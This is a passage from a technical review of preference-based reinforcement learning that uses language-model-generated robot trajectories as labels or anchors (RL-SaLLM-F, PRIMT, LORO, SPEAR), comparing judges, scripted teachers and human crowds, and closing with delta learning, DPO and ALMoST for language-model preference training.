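The errors also do more harm as the reward model improves. For an imagined pair, the derivative of the loss with respect to $R_G$ is $P(G\succ A)-1$. If the reward model correctly gives a bad imagined trajectory a 5% chance of winning, the derivative is −0.95, which pushes $R_G$ strongly in the wrong direction. If it gives a good imagined trajectory a 95% chance, the derivative is only −0.05, so one wrong label pushes as hard as 19 right ones. Late in training, the real clips are better and harder to beat, which should make wrong labels more common. This could explain why imagined pairs alone led to fast early gains and later instability, though Tu and colleagues did not test this.

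### Learning the origin instead of the task

The reward model could also learn to recognise whether the language model generated a trajectory. This risk is an inference from how the loss works, and Tu and colleagues report no test for it. In every imagined pair, the generated trajectory is labelled as the better one, so any feature that separates its states from real ones predicts those labels perfectly, even if the feature is unrelated to the task. Identical coordinates for the gripper and button could be such a feature.

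Suppose the reward has two parts, a weight $w$ on progress and a weight $v$ on the mark, and both start at zero. An imagined trajectory has 2 more total progress than the other trajectory in its pair and carries the mark in five of its ten states. The first gradient step then raises $v$ two and a half times as much as $w$, and the mark accounts for 86% of the resulting reward gap. Once that gap is large, the predicted probability is close to 1, and further training on the pair changes $w$ very little.

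Judged pairs do not correct this. Both clips in each pair come from the simulator, so neither carries the mark, and the derivative with respect to $v$ is zero. The reward model can still learn about progress from these pairs. An inflated $v$ does no direct harm while the policy stays away from marked states, but a policy that learns to imitate those states would be rewarded for it.

The results on the public dataset suggest that the reward model did not mainly learn to recognise the language model's style. Those clips came from an agent acting in a simulator, so a reward model that had learned only the style would have gained nothing on them. The test does not rule out a smaller effect. A direct check would be to have the language model write deliberately bad trajectories and see whether the reward model still scores them above ordinary failures. Running the imagined motions in the simulator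 and storing only the states the robot reaches would remove many of the marks that identify generated trajectories.

### The objection from harder tasks

MetaWorld suits the assumption because a few coordinates describe each state and success mostly means bringing one point to another. Wang and colleagues compared RL-SaLLM-F with their own method, PRIMT, on tasks that included three from ManiSkill, a benchmark with many more state and action variables. In these three tasks, the robot had to pick up household objects, stack one cube on another, or insert a peg into a hole. RL-SaLLM-F struggled on them early in training. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of writing good trajectories directly as low-level numbers, and call it "highly misleading" to assume that such trajectories are always better in these tasks.

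Their final results fit that account. PRIMT's average lead over RL-SaLLM-F was 32% on MetaWorld, 19% on two locomotion tasks and 109% on ManiSkill. But PRIMT also uses a different judge and other kinds of generated data, so the gap can't be attributed to the assumption alone. Wang and colleagues did not report how often the imagined trajectories were actually worse.

Wang and colleagues also ran RL-SaLLM-F, using its published code but with their own prompts, GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini, and up to 20,000 labels instead of 2,000. A run on MetaWorld cost them about $83. The new prompts may not have mattered much for labelling, since Tu and colleagues found that adding a worked example to theirs changed agreement by only half a percentage point, and the larger model should have helped. A more serious difference is that Wang and colleagues used clips of 100 steps, while Tu and colleagues used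 ten. If the imagined trajectories had to match that length, as the original format check requires, the language model had to write ten times as many states and keep them consistent with the task. Some of the trouble on ManiSkill may come from this rather than from the tasks themselves.

The judge could check each label by comparing the imagined trajectory with the one it is paired with before it is stored. This would improve the labels only if the judge is right more often than the assumption that the imagined trajectory is better. On MetaWorld, the judge was right about 65–72% of the time on buffer pairs that passed the swap check, and probably more often on imagined pairs, where the gap in quality is usually larger. A judge with 80% accuracy would make the labels worse if nine in ten imagined trajectories were better, but much more reliable if only half were, as may happen on a peg insertion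 task.

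## Generated trajectories as non-optimal anchors: how PRIMT works

A judge can assess a generated trajectory only if the system stores it without a label. PRIMT, which Wang and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, stores its generated trajectories this way. Before training starts, a language model produces 200 trajectories for the task, some of which complete it and some of which fail. PRIMT puts them in the buffer that supplies the comparisons. When comparing a generated trajectory with another, the judge can prefer either one or remain undecided.

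Wang and colleagues call this step foresight generation and treat the generated clips as anchors. These clips have a recognisable purpose, which makes the clips next to them easier to judge.

### From a task description to 200 trajectories

The prompt has three steps. The language model, GPT-4o, first splits the task into three to five phases and gives each one a name, a subgoal that defines success, a type of movement, and a way of respecting physical limits. It then translates the phases into Python functions called motion primitives, which are reusable movements such as approaching an object. Finally, the program runs many times with different starting states, such as the position of the robot or the object, and different strategy parameters, such as the approach angle, lifting height and speed.

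In the MetaWorld task Door Open, a robot arm has to pull a hinged door open by its handle. The prompt for this task defines each time step as a row of 15 numbers:

| Position in the row | Content |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Gripper position |
| 4 | Gripper opening (0 is closed, 1 is open) |
| 5–7 | Door handle position |
| 8–11 | Door handle orientation |
| 12–14 | Action: change in gripper position |
| 15 | Action: gripper torque |

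A trajectory must have exactly 100 rows, with no large jumps between them, and the arm must not hit the table. The actions must also match the movement. For example, if the gripper covers 0.4 units in 40 steps as it approaches the handle, its position changes by 0.01 per step, and the action entries must show the same 0.01.

The prompt also gives the directions of the axes and the handle's starting and target positions. The gripper should be open during the approach, closed while it handles the door, and open again at the end. The program template has one function per phase, from "approach" to "release", and joins their outputs into a single list. For this task, the phases in between would presumably close the gripper on the handle and pull.

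Each run produces a record with an identifier, the starting state, the strategy parameters and the 100 rows, but no preference label. The 200 records total 20,000 steps, all available before the robot moves, so they could replace some of the undirected warm-up that Katkuri and colleagues consider a problem on real robots.

The template includes an instruction to make actions and positions match. A simulator would do this automatically, which suggests that the program calculates the states itself. If so, the program also determines how the door moves. A real handle swings on an arc around the hinge, but the program could move it in a straight line. The example inputs also contain errors. The target lies at −0.2 on one axis, although the format limits gripper positions to between 0 and 1, and the starting orientation is four zeros, which is not a valid rotation. Mistakes like these do less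 damage when a judge can still give the trajectory a low rating.

### Why the language model writes code

One Door Open trajectory contains 1,500 numbers, so 200 trajectories contain 300,000. A language model that wrote these out directly would have to keep every row consistent with the one before. Wang and colleagues argue that having the model write code instead gives more coherent and physically feasible trajectories than asking it for the numbers, as Tu and colleagues did. A loop in the program calculates the positions from a formula, which makes the motion smooth. Once the program exists, generating more trajectories takes almost no extra computation.

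*Language Models as Zero-Shot Trajectory Generators* (Kwon, Di Palo and Johns, 2023) compared the two formats on a real robot arm. GPT-4 received the output of an object detector but no example motions, and had to produce the gripper's whole path for everyday tasks such as wiping a plate with a sponge. In one version it wrote code that calculated the path, and in the other it listed the positions itself. Both worked about equally well on most tasks, but on intricate shapes, such as a circle or a five-pointed star, code succeeded 60% of the time and lists 10%. These percentages come from only five trials per task for each version. The result is still plausible, because a circle takes one line of trigonometry in code, while a list needs dozens of coordinates that all have to fit.

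The same experiments support making a plan first. Without instructions to reason step by step, GPT-4 often left out necessary actions, such as opening or closing the gripper. Removing these instructions made more difference than removing any other part of the prompt that Kwon and colleagues tested.

With code, one mistake can affect every trajectory. Kwon and colleagues saw GPT-4 write a fixed gripper height into a function and then reuse the function at a step that needed a different height. If one program produces all 200 trajectories, a mistake like this could make them all miss the handle in the same way, unless the strategy parameters vary the height. Two hundred runs of one program are therefore probably less diverse than 200 independent attempts.

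### Successes, purposeful failures and random motion

Wang and colleagues illustrate the outcome with pictures from Button Press. Some generated trajectories press the button, from different starting positions and with the gripper at different heights. Others approach the button plausibly but fail to press it. The last pictures show the policy's early exploration, in which the arm moves without visible aim. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the generated trajectories succeeded.

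A failed attempt can still be useful because a comparison only needs one clip to be better than the other. Suppose the gripper in a generated clip reaches the button but slips off its edge, while the other clip shows random motion. The judge has a clear reason to prefer the attempt, and the reward model learns that being near the button deserves some reward. A policy that has never touched the button needs to learn this first. Comparing a successful press with random motion would teach this too, but the press could be so much better that, as in the earlier information example, the label would reveal little about the size of the reward.

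The same failed attempt is also useful when compared with a successful one. Both clips show the approach, so they differ mostly in the press itself. The attempt should win the first comparison and lose this one, but the rule used by Tu and colleagues always makes the generated trajectory the winner, so it cannot record the loss.

However, the judge has to notice these differences. Wang and colleagues give examples from Door Open in which GPT-4o judged each pair from images and again from coordinates. In one pair, both attempts fail and end in similar positions. GPT-4o couldn't decide from the images, but from the coordinates it preferred the arm that moved more consistently towards the handle. In another pair, only one attempt opens the door. GPT-4o picked the successful one from the images, but judged the two equally successful from the coordinates. Judging a near miss and a success as equal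 would remove the information that comparing them should provide.

### How anchors enter the comparisons

PRIMT uses PEBBLE as its learning algorithm and chooses queries by ensemble disagreement. *SURF* (2022), also built on PEBBLE, draws pairs at random and keeps those on which the predictions of three reward models have the highest variance.

Here is an invented example with two candidate pairs:

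| Pair | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two random clips | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.497 | about 0.00016 |
| An anchor and a random clip | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.567 | about 0.08 |

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. For the anchor pair this is

$$\frac{(0.20-0.567)^2+(0.60-0.567)^2+(0.90-0.567)^2}{3}\approx 0.08,$$

which is about 500 times the value for the random pair. The system therefore asks about the anchor pair first.

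Anchors would appear in many early queries even without this rule. If PRIMT keeps PEBBLE's 10,000 exploration steps, the 20,000 generated steps make up two-thirds of the buffer at the first query. If the system draws both clips at random, 44% of pairs contain one anchor and one exploratory clip, 44% contain two anchors, and 11% contain none. By the time the robot has taken 180,000 steps of its own, anchors make up a tenth of the buffer, and 81% of random pairs contain none. The anchors' influence fades as the policy starts to produce better clips, provided the policy does improve.

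Pairs with two anchors also help stop the reward model from learning to recognise generated trajectories instead of good ones. This risk is especially high when generated trajectories always win. PRIMT's judge reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because an anchor will still usually beat random motion. When both clips come from the same program, however, both are generated, so that can't explain the label, and the reward model has to learn from a difference in what the robot did. RL-SaLLM-F never makes such comparisons.

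### Would untrained reward models disagree more about anchors?

Wang and colleagues state that pairs of an anchor and a random clip are more likely to be selected because the ensemble disagrees more about them, but they do not measure whether it does. This explanation isn't obviously true, since before the first label the reward models have random weights, which contain no information about doors or buttons.

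There is a reason to expect it that has little to do with purpose. Suppose each reward model has a single weight $w$ on how close the gripper is to the handle. As in the earlier one-feature example, its prediction depends only on $w$ times the difference in total closeness between the two clips.

Random weights alone can produce numbers like those in the table. Suppose the three untrained models have weights of −0.046, 0.014 and 0.073. The gripper is on average 0.3 units closer to the handle in the anchor than in the random clip, which adds up to 30 over 100 steps. The models then predict that the anchor has a 20%, 60% and 90% chance of winning, as in the table. Two random clips might differ by only 0.01 units on average, or 1 in total, so the predictions would be 49%, 50% and 52%, with a variance of about 0.00015.

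The distance between the clips creates the disagreement, regardless of which clip is better. If the anchor were replaced by a clip in which the arm spent 100 steps stuck in a far corner, 0.3 units further from the handle than in the random clip, the predictions would be 80%, 40% and 10%. The variance would be the same, so the selection rule would be just as likely to choose that pair. PEBBLE's exploration phase is also designed to reach unusual states, so some pairs of exploratory clips may differ as much as an anchor pair does. Anchors probably attract more early queries than ordinary random motion, but how many more depends on how varied the rest of the buffer is.

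The advantage should also shrink quickly. Once a few labels have trained all three models to reward closeness, their weights might be 0.10, 0.12 and 0.15. They then give the anchor a 95%, 97% and 99% chance of winning, and the variance falls to about 0.0002. The label is now nearly certain, so the system would do better to query a different pair, such as a near miss and a success.

It is unclear how much this depends on the selection rule. *LEMUR* (2026), which learns several objectives from preferences at once, found that clip length mattered more than how it chose queries. Lee and colleagues also found that longer clips gave a more meaningful signal than single steps, probably because they provide more context. PRIMT's clips are 100 steps long, so each one can show most or all of an attempt. If clip length matters more than selection in PRIMT too, the anchors would help mainly by being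 in the buffer, whichever rule selects the queries.

### How the pairs get their labels

PRIMT uses GPT-4o as two judges. One reads the trajectories as text, and the other looks at still images, about 10–20 per trajectory in MetaWorld, from moments when the robot pauses, turns abruptly or starts a new phase. Each judge compares a pair of trajectories several times, in random order, and each time gives a label (A, B or undecided) and a confidence from 0 to 1. The judge's final label is the one it gave most often. Its overall confidence is usually the average of the mean confidence of the answers with that label and the share of all answers with that label. If four out of five answers are A, with a mean confidence of 0.9, the overall confidence is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85. Weighted logical rules then combine the two judges' results. When the judges agree and at least one is confident, their shared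 label is used. When they disagree, the rules favour a confident image judge if the images look very different, and a confident text judge if one trajectory is much less smooth than the other. If neither judge is confident, the pair counts as undecided, and the loss function printed in the paper excludes it.

Wang and colleagues implement each rule as a penalty for labels that violate it. For a rule with three conditions, the standard penalty adds the conditions' truth values (each from 0 to 1), subtracts 2, subtracts how strongly the system supports the label in question, and replaces negative results with zero. The appendix subtracts 3 instead of 2. The truth values add up to at most 3, so that penalty would always be zero and the rule would have no effect. This is presumably a misprint, and anyone reimplementing the method from the paper would need to subtract 2 instead.

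### Edits to the winner during training

Anchors don't show which moment in a 100-step clip made it better. To address this, PRIMT generates a second kind of trajectory during training, which the paper calls a counterfactual. After a clear preference, the language model identifies the steps that seem to explain it and changes one of them slightly to make the winning clip worse. For example, it might add a short hesitation before the gripper grasps a cube and smooth the two or three steps on either side. PRIMT makes up to five such variants per trajectory, discards those that differ too much from the original, and has the text judge confirm that the edited version is worse. An extra term in the loss then trains the reward model to score the original higher at the edited steps and to score both versions the same elsewhere. A reward that depends only on the state already gives identical states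 the same score, so the second part of this term only has an effect where the surrounding states have changed slightly.

### Warm-starting the policy instead: LORO

Generated behaviour can also train the policy directly, without a reward model. *Improving the Data-efficiency of Reinforcement Learning by Warm-starting with LLM* (Duong, Yang and Zhang, 2025) introduces one such method, LORO. Qwen 2.5, a language model with 7 billion parameters, plays the first ten episodes of a task. At each step it reads a description of the situation, reasons about it and picks an action, and the environment returns the true reward. LORO trains a small policy on this data for 1,000 steps, then discards the data and continues with ordinary reinforcement learning.

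LORO's assumption about the generated data resembles PRIMT's. The language model doesn't have to play well, but its trajectories must cover the states and actions that an optimal policy would use. In six small environments, including balancing a pole on a cart and a simplified version of Pong, LORO did better than both the language model and reinforcement learning from scratch. Duong and colleagues report that LORO needed between a half and a tenth as much data as learning from scratch to learn the best policy. In one test on the pole-balancing task, however, LORO did worse than learning from scratch, perhaps because the task is so easy.

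The content of the data mattered. Pre-training on the actions of a random policy, or on the early experience of an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, did not bring the same benefit. Muslimani and Taylor had found that random behaviour could be a good starting point for a reward model because it shows what deserves a low reward. It is less useful to a policy, which needs examples of what to do.

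LORO's results can't show whether anchors improve a learned reward, because the environment scored every action correctly. When the language model played badly, its actions received low rewards, and the policy could learn to avoid the mistake. Preference-based learning has no such score. A newly initialised reward model could score the generated steps, but its scores would be arbitrary.

The two approaches may still overlap inside PRIMT. Wang and colleagues write in one place that the anchors go into the trajectory buffer, and in another that they go into the replay buffer. In PEBBLE, the policy also learns from the replay buffer, so if the anchors are there, the policy trains on them too, using rewards from the current reward model. The policy could then learn from their actions how to approach the handle before it has done so itself, much as in LORO, although impossible transitions could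 also mislead it. Faster learning with anchors could therefore come from a better reward, from training the policy on the anchors, or from both. Running PRIMT with the anchors used only for preference queries would separate these effects.

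## What PRIMT's experiments show about learning speed and reward quality

Wang and colleagues mostly tested PRIMT as a whole, so their main results reflect the anchors, the two judges and the edited trajectories together. Only one set of runs, on two tasks, isolates the anchors. In those runs, the anchors sped up early learning but made little difference to final performance.

### The main experiment

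The main experiment covered eight simulated tasks. Three came from MetaWorld (Button Press, Door Open and Sweep Into), three from ManiSkill (PickSingleYCB, StackCube and PegInsertionSide) and two from the DeepMind Control Suite (Hopper Stand and Walker Walk). Each method had five runs per task, with up to 20,000 labels per run. PRIMT competed with five other methods:

- RL-VLM-F, in which a vision-language model compares images of the trajectories;
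- RL-SaLLM-F, which always counts its generated trajectories as winners;
- PrefCLM, which pools the evaluations of several language models;
- PrefMul, which gives one model the text and the images together;
- PrefGT, in which a scripted teacher labels the pairs.

All six used PEBBLE as the learning algorithm and ensemble disagreement to choose queries. GPT-4o was the judge in every method except PrefGT.

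PRIMT did better than the other methods that rely on a language model. It came close to PrefGT overall, beat it on Sweep Into and PegInsertionSide, and generally learned faster at the start. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that received the true reward at every step did best on all eight tasks, and PRIMT was between 1.9% and 17.3% behind it.

In their conference talk, Wang and colleagues attributed the fast start to less ambiguous queries. The comparison with PrefGT can't establish this, because PrefGT used different labels and also lacked anchors and edited trajectories. Adding the anchors to PrefGT would be a cleaner test, but Wang and colleagues do not report such a run. The same scripted teacher would label the pairs with and without anchors, so the judge's mistakes could not affect the result.

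### What changed without the anchors

The ablation used Door Open and PickSingleYCB. Without the anchors, PRIMT learned more slowly at first but reached a similar final success rate. Without the edited trajectories, the final success rate fell significantly.

This fits the idea that anchors help with the cold start and then lose their influence as the policy improves. It also means anchors matter mainly when labels or robot time are scarce. Wang and colleagues show the speed-up as learning curves but do not report how many labels or steps the anchors saved. PegInsertionSide would have been a more demanding test, because a policy without anchors might never start learning on a task that hard, and then the final results would differ too.

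The judges were also undecided more often without the anchors. Wang and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that anchors reduce query ambiguity, but adding anchors would lower the overall undecided rate even if ordinary pairs stayed just as hard to judge. Suppose the judges are undecided on 60% of ordinary early pairs and 10% of pairs that include an anchor. If half the queries include an anchor, the overall rate drops to 35%. Since PRIMT leaves undecided pairs out of its loss, 100 queries then produce 65 usable labels instead of 40.

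Some of those extra labels may be of little use, since pairs with an obvious winner add little information once the direction of the reward is known. As with RL-SaLLM-F, a higher share of correct labels may also be due to easier queries rather than a better judge.

### Does the learned reward match the true one?

Wang and colleagues compared the learned reward with the benchmark's reward at each step, using the coefficient of determination:

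$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_t (r_t-\hat r_t)^2}{\sum_t (r_t-\bar r)^2}.$$

Here $r_t$ is the true reward, $\hat r_t$ is the learned reward and $\bar r$ is the average true reward. A perfect match gives 1, predicting the average at every step gives 0, and worse predictions give negative values.

| Task | PRIMT | PRIMT without edited trajectories | RL-VLM-F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button Press | 0.87 | 0.53 | −0.61 |
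| PickSingleYCB | 0.84 | 0.34 | −0.05 |
| StackCube | 0.78 | −2.28 | −1.50 |
| Door Open | 0.64 | 0.15 | −4.72 |
| PegInsertionSide | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.37 |

The edited trajectories clearly helped on all five tasks. A version that kept the edits but dropped the extra loss term also did worse than full PRIMT on all five. But every version of PRIMT in this analysis had the anchors, so the analysis does not measure their effect on the reward.

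The comparison between the last two columns is the closest thing to a test. PRIMT without edited trajectories still had the anchors and two judges, while RL-VLM-F had no anchors and one judge. This version's reward matched better on three tasks and worse on two, so anchors and better judging together did not reliably produce an accurate reward.

$R^2$ is a strict measure, however. Suppose the true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the learned reward is the cube of the true one. The learned reward ranks every state correctly, but its $R^2$ is only about 0.09. A policy could still learn the task from such a reward, which may be why methods with negative $R^2$ sometimes succeed.

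Final success rates on the two ablation tasks were similar with and without the anchors, which suggests that the reward was about as useful by the end of training either way. Any difference in reward quality should be largest when only a few hundred labels have been used, but Wang and colleagues did not measure it at that point.

### A better reward, or a better-informed policy?

Anchors could speed up early learning through a better reward or, if they are also in the replay buffer, by training the policy directly.

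Kadkol and Wong (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, show that this approach can work. They had a language model write a rule-based policy for small grid worlds, where an agent must do tasks such as finding a key, unlocking a door and fetching a box. They ran this policy, kept the successful episodes, and trained the agent's value network on them before reinforcement learning began. Over five runs per task, the pretrained agent learned faster at first than an agent without pretraining. On the tasks with a locked door, the agent without pretraining scored close to zero for most of training.

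The environment supplied the true reward throughout, so a better reward model can't explain the gain. The stored episodes may not explain all of it, because the language model's policy also chose some of the agent's exploratory actions. A grid world is also much simpler than a robot arm. Kadkol and Wong discarded failed episodes in this experiment to keep them from spoiling the buffer, while PRIMT keeps its failed episodes, which an untrained reward model can't distinguish from successes.

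Four versions of PRIMT would separate the two routes:

| Anchors in the query pool | Anchors in the replay buffer | What a faster start would mean |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | (baseline) |
| Yes | No | Anchors help through the comparisons |
| No | Yes | The policy learns from the anchors directly |
| Yes | Yes | Either or both |

Even this would not fully isolate reward quality, because a better policy produces clearer clips, which improve the reward model. To avoid this, one could collect a fixed set of exploratory clips and train two reward models on the same number of labels, one with anchors in the pool and one without. One could then test how well each model predicts the better clip in new pairs recorded from the robot. Finally, one could freeze both reward models and train a new policy on each, starting with an empty replay buffer. If the policy trained on the anchor-based reward did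 better, the improvement would have to come from the reward.

### Harder tasks, real robots and cost

Wang and colleagues also tested PRIMT on a task in which two robot arms fit a peg into a hole. Its best success rate during training was 65%, compared with 33% for the RL-VLM-F baseline and 78% for the scripted teacher. They call this result preliminary. The gap between PRIMT and the scripted teacher was wider than on most of the simpler tasks.

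The real-robot trials used a Kinova Jaco arm running policies trained in simulation. PRIMT lifted a block in 7 of 10 trials and stacked one block on another in 6 of 10, while PrefCLM managed 4 and 2. With ten trials each, neither difference is statistically significant on its own. Since all the learning took place in simulation, the trials don't show whether anchors would save time on a physical robot.

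PRIMT's language model calls cost about $120 per task on MetaWorld, $80 on ManiSkill and $124 on the locomotion tasks, 38–47% more than for RL-VLM-F or RL-SaLLM-F. Wang and colleagues do not break this down, but most of the money probably went on judging and editing, since the anchors need only one program per task. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4o-mini cut the cost by 94%, but performance fell by 16–26% on the two tasks they tested.

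The PRIMT paper estimates that 20,000 human labels would cost $1,000–2,000, at 5 to 10 cents each. The talk estimates that 10,000 human comparisons would take about 84 hours, at 30 seconds each, so these prices imply pay of $6–12 an hour. PRIMT is clearly cheaper than human labelling. The claim that it performs within 1–3% of human feedback is less certain, because the figure comes from a comparison with PrefGT, which was trained on labels from a scripted teacher, not from people.

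### The same model writes and judges

GPT-4o writes the anchors, judges them, and checks its own edits to winning trajectories. It may favour its own work, as language models that grade text can, but a shared mistake seems the greater risk with robot trajectories. If GPT-4o wrote a program that moved a door handle in a straight line, it could make the same mistake as a judge and accept the trajectory as a success. Taking the most common of several answers would not help if they all contained the same error. The image judge might notice the error, but it is also GPT-4o and could make the same mistake.

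Smoothness is another possible source of bias. Anchors are usually much smoother than exploratory motion, and in one of the paper's examples the text judge preferred the smoother of two successful attempts. When two clips differ greatly in smoothness, as an anchor and an exploratory clip usually do, PRIMT's rule for settling disagreements favours a confident text judge. The judge most likely to reward smoothness may therefore have extra influence over these pairs. This should do little harm early on, when the anchor is usually better. Later, a smooth anchor that fails the task could be preferred to a jerky clip that completes it.

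Wang and colleagues had evidence for the rule. On 200 Button Press pairs labelled by human experts, the text judge was generally more accurate when the difference in smoothness was larger. However, they do not report accuracy separately for pairs with a generated trajectory, which would be needed to detect a bias towards anchors. The switch to GPT-4o-mini doesn't help detect this bias, because the writer and the judge apparently changed together. A judge from a different developer would be more informative, although models trained on similar data may share some mistakes.

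Studies from 2026 point to other faults in model judges. In *SPEAR*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) started from RL-VLM-F's prompt and found that the model often favoured the second clip and attributed details of one clip to the other. PRIMT shuffles the clip order, which should deal with the first problem but not the second. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) compares single images because vision-language models are still less reliable with several images or with video in complex scenes. PRIMT's image judge has to work from many images at once.

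Adding a few labels from a more reliable source can limit such errors. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) trains the reward model on easily obtained labels from a vision-language model and selected labels from an oracle, and also uses the oracle's labels to improve the vision-language model. In PRIMT, pairs with an anchor would be sensible candidates for oracle labels.

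### When "correct" means agreeing with a script

PRIMT's accuracy figures count a label as correct if it matches the scripted teacher's. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a scripted teacher's labels represent people by comparing them with labels from a crowd of 2,033 people. The tasks were making a simulated two-legged robot stand, walk and run. Fifty people judged each pair, and their most common answer became the crowd's label. The scripted teacher and the crowd each supplied 1,000 labels per task over ten rounds.

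In the first round, the crowd and the scripted teacher labelled the same pairs. The table shows how often they agreed and how well the resulting policies did. A return of 1 means a policy performed as well as one trained on the true reward over the same period.

| Task | Matching labels, first round | Return after first round (crowd / script) | Return after last round (crowd / script) |
|---|---|---|---|
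| Stand | 71% | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.61 / 0.96 |
| Walk | 75% | 0.87 / 0.69 | 0.80 / 0.91 |
| Run | 58% | 1.01 / 0.96 | 0.53 / 0.60 |

Policies trained on the crowd's labels were better than those trained on the scripted teacher's after the first round, about as good in the middle rounds, and worse after the last. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that scripted teachers are good enough for developing methods, but that results from the end of training may not apply to human teachers.

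This matters for anchors because they have their effect at the start, when the scripted teacher is a questionable standard. A judge that always gave the crowd's answer would have failed to match 25–42% of the scripted labels in the first round. PRIMT's early lead over PrefGT may also be partly due to the weakness of scripted labels at that stage. However, Metcalf and colleagues used only exploratory clips. People and scripts would probably agree more often about a pair that includes an anchor, since one clip would show behaviour with an obvious purpose.

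The scripted teacher never declared a tie in the first round, but the crowd often did, and Metcalf and colleagues think this is why the crowd's labels worked better. PRIMT discards tied pairs. Keeping them might provide part of the benefit it gets from anchors with less effort, at least if the judge is undecided because the clips are equally good. The ties that Tu and colleagues tried may instead have come from a judge that was guessing.

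Training on clearer pairs did not always produce better policies either. When Metcalf and colleagues used the 100 first-round pairs that people agreed about most, the policies did worse than with 100 random pairs on standing (0.55 against 0.66) and walking (0.56 against 0.87), and slightly better on running. A drop in undecided labels therefore does not by itself show that a set of queries has become more useful.

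Other comparisons of human and scripted labels also had mixed results. Christiano and colleagues found that human labels were between half as efficient and just as efficient as scripted ones on most of their simulated robot tasks. Human labels did better on a four-legged robot, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer an upright posture. In tests of *MENTOR* (2024), a method for breaking long tasks into subgoals, human and scripted labels differed on 10–20% of pairs but led to similar learning speeds.

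People also have expectations that a scripted teacher doesn't. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a study in which people's preferences depended on what they believed the agent could do. Anchors could change those beliefs. Someone who has just watched a generated trajectory in which the robot opens a door may judge the robot's own attempts more harshly, or may prefer an ambitious failure to a cautious one. A scripted teacher would label those attempts the same way with or without anchors, so PRIMT's experiments could not have revealed such an effect.

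### Other ways past the cold start

PRIMT does not appear to have been independently replicated yet, but later work addresses the same problem differently. In SPEAR, Wu and colleagues have a vision-language model write a rough reward function instead of trajectories, such as one that rewards the gripper for moving closer to an object. The policy trains on this reward while the system collects comparisons, then switches to the reward learned from those comparisons once it stops improving. The judge therefore compares only clips of the robot's own behaviour, which contain no invented physics. SPEAR also favours pairs that are informative and that it predicts the judge can decide.

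On six MetaWorld tasks, SPEAR succeeded 88.2% of the time on average, compared with 65.3% for RL-VLM-F and 46.4% for Text2Reward, which relies entirely on a reward function written by a language model. The gap was largest on Drawer Open, where SPEAR succeeded 87% of the time, Text2Reward 17% and RL-VLM-F 11%. A rough reward seems to be much more useful as a starting point than as the final target, although SPEAR's choice of queries also contributed to its lead. SPEAR's main comparison leaves out PRIMT, so it is unclear whether a generated reward is a better starting point than generated trajectories. SPEAR learned three tasks entirely on a real two-armed robot, which PRIMT has not done.

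A more radical option is to avoid learning each reward from scratch. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a general reward model on a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, including failed attempts. If such a model can distinguish near misses from random motion on a new task, anchors would add much less.

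## Ranking answers by which model wrote them: delta learning

Preference training for a language model usually starts from a model that already writes fluent answers, so its cold start is milder than a robot's. The expensive part is finding out which of two fluent answers is better, for hundreds of thousands of prompts. One shortcut is to rank the answers by which model wrote them. Two models from the same family, one larger than the other, answer the same prompt. The larger model's answer is labelled as the better one ("chosen") and the smaller model's as the worse one ("rejected"), without anyone reading them first.

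This method assumes only that the chosen answer is better than a weaker model's answer more often than not. The chosen answer doesn't have to be good, or even as good as what the model in training could write.

### DPO and its implicit reward

Most work on such pairs uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023 that does without a separate reward model. DPO defines the reward of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

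$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model being trained gives this answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen copy from before training, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. An answer has a positive reward if training has made it more likely. The reward is called implicit because nobody fits it as a separate function.

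Putting the implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the loss for one pair. In the notation of Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, with $y^+$ for the chosen answer and $y^-$ for the rejected one, it is

$$\ell=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

At the first step the model and its frozen copy are identical, so every reward is zero and the predicted probability that the chosen answer is preferred is 50% for every pair. Training then raises the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, and each pair affects the updates less as the gap between its two rewards grows.

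A separate reward model can score the new answers that a policy writes during reinforcement learning. DPO uses only the stored answers, which takes less compute but leaves the policy's new answers unscored. Its loss depends only on the difference between the rewards of the chosen and rejected answers, so it can fall while both become less likely, provided the rejected one's likelihood drops faster.

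### ALMoST: a reward model trained on a rule of thumb

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023) trained a separate reward model on rankings of this kind in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, two years before delta learning was named. For their system, ALMoST, they assumed that a larger model gives better answers than a smaller one, and that more and better example conversations in the prompt also improve the answers. Five versions of LLaMA answered 10,000 prompts. The top-ranked version had 30 billion parameters and three carefully written examples, and the lowest-ranked had 7 billion parameters and one example.

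Five ranked answers make ten pairs, so the prompts could have produced 100,000 comparisons. Kim and colleagues kept only 13,000, because wrong labels had made reward model training unstable. One filter removed evasive answers and most pairs with a very short winner. Another kept a pair only if a second reward model, trained on 20,000 pairs of answers from the StackExchange question-and-answer sites, ranked the two answers in the same order, so ALMoST did not rely only on which model wrote each answer.

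The reward model picked the better answer in 76.0% of 221 test comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Vicuna-7B, a model trained on ChatGPT conversations, scored 74.7%, or three fewer correct answers. Kim and colleagues then used the reward model to train a 7-billion-parameter chatbot. People preferred the chatbot to Alpaca, which had learned from a commercial model's outputs, in 55% of comparisons, but preferred it to Vicuna in only 25%. These results are respectable for a ranking that no person made, though the filters make it hard to say how good the raw ranking was.

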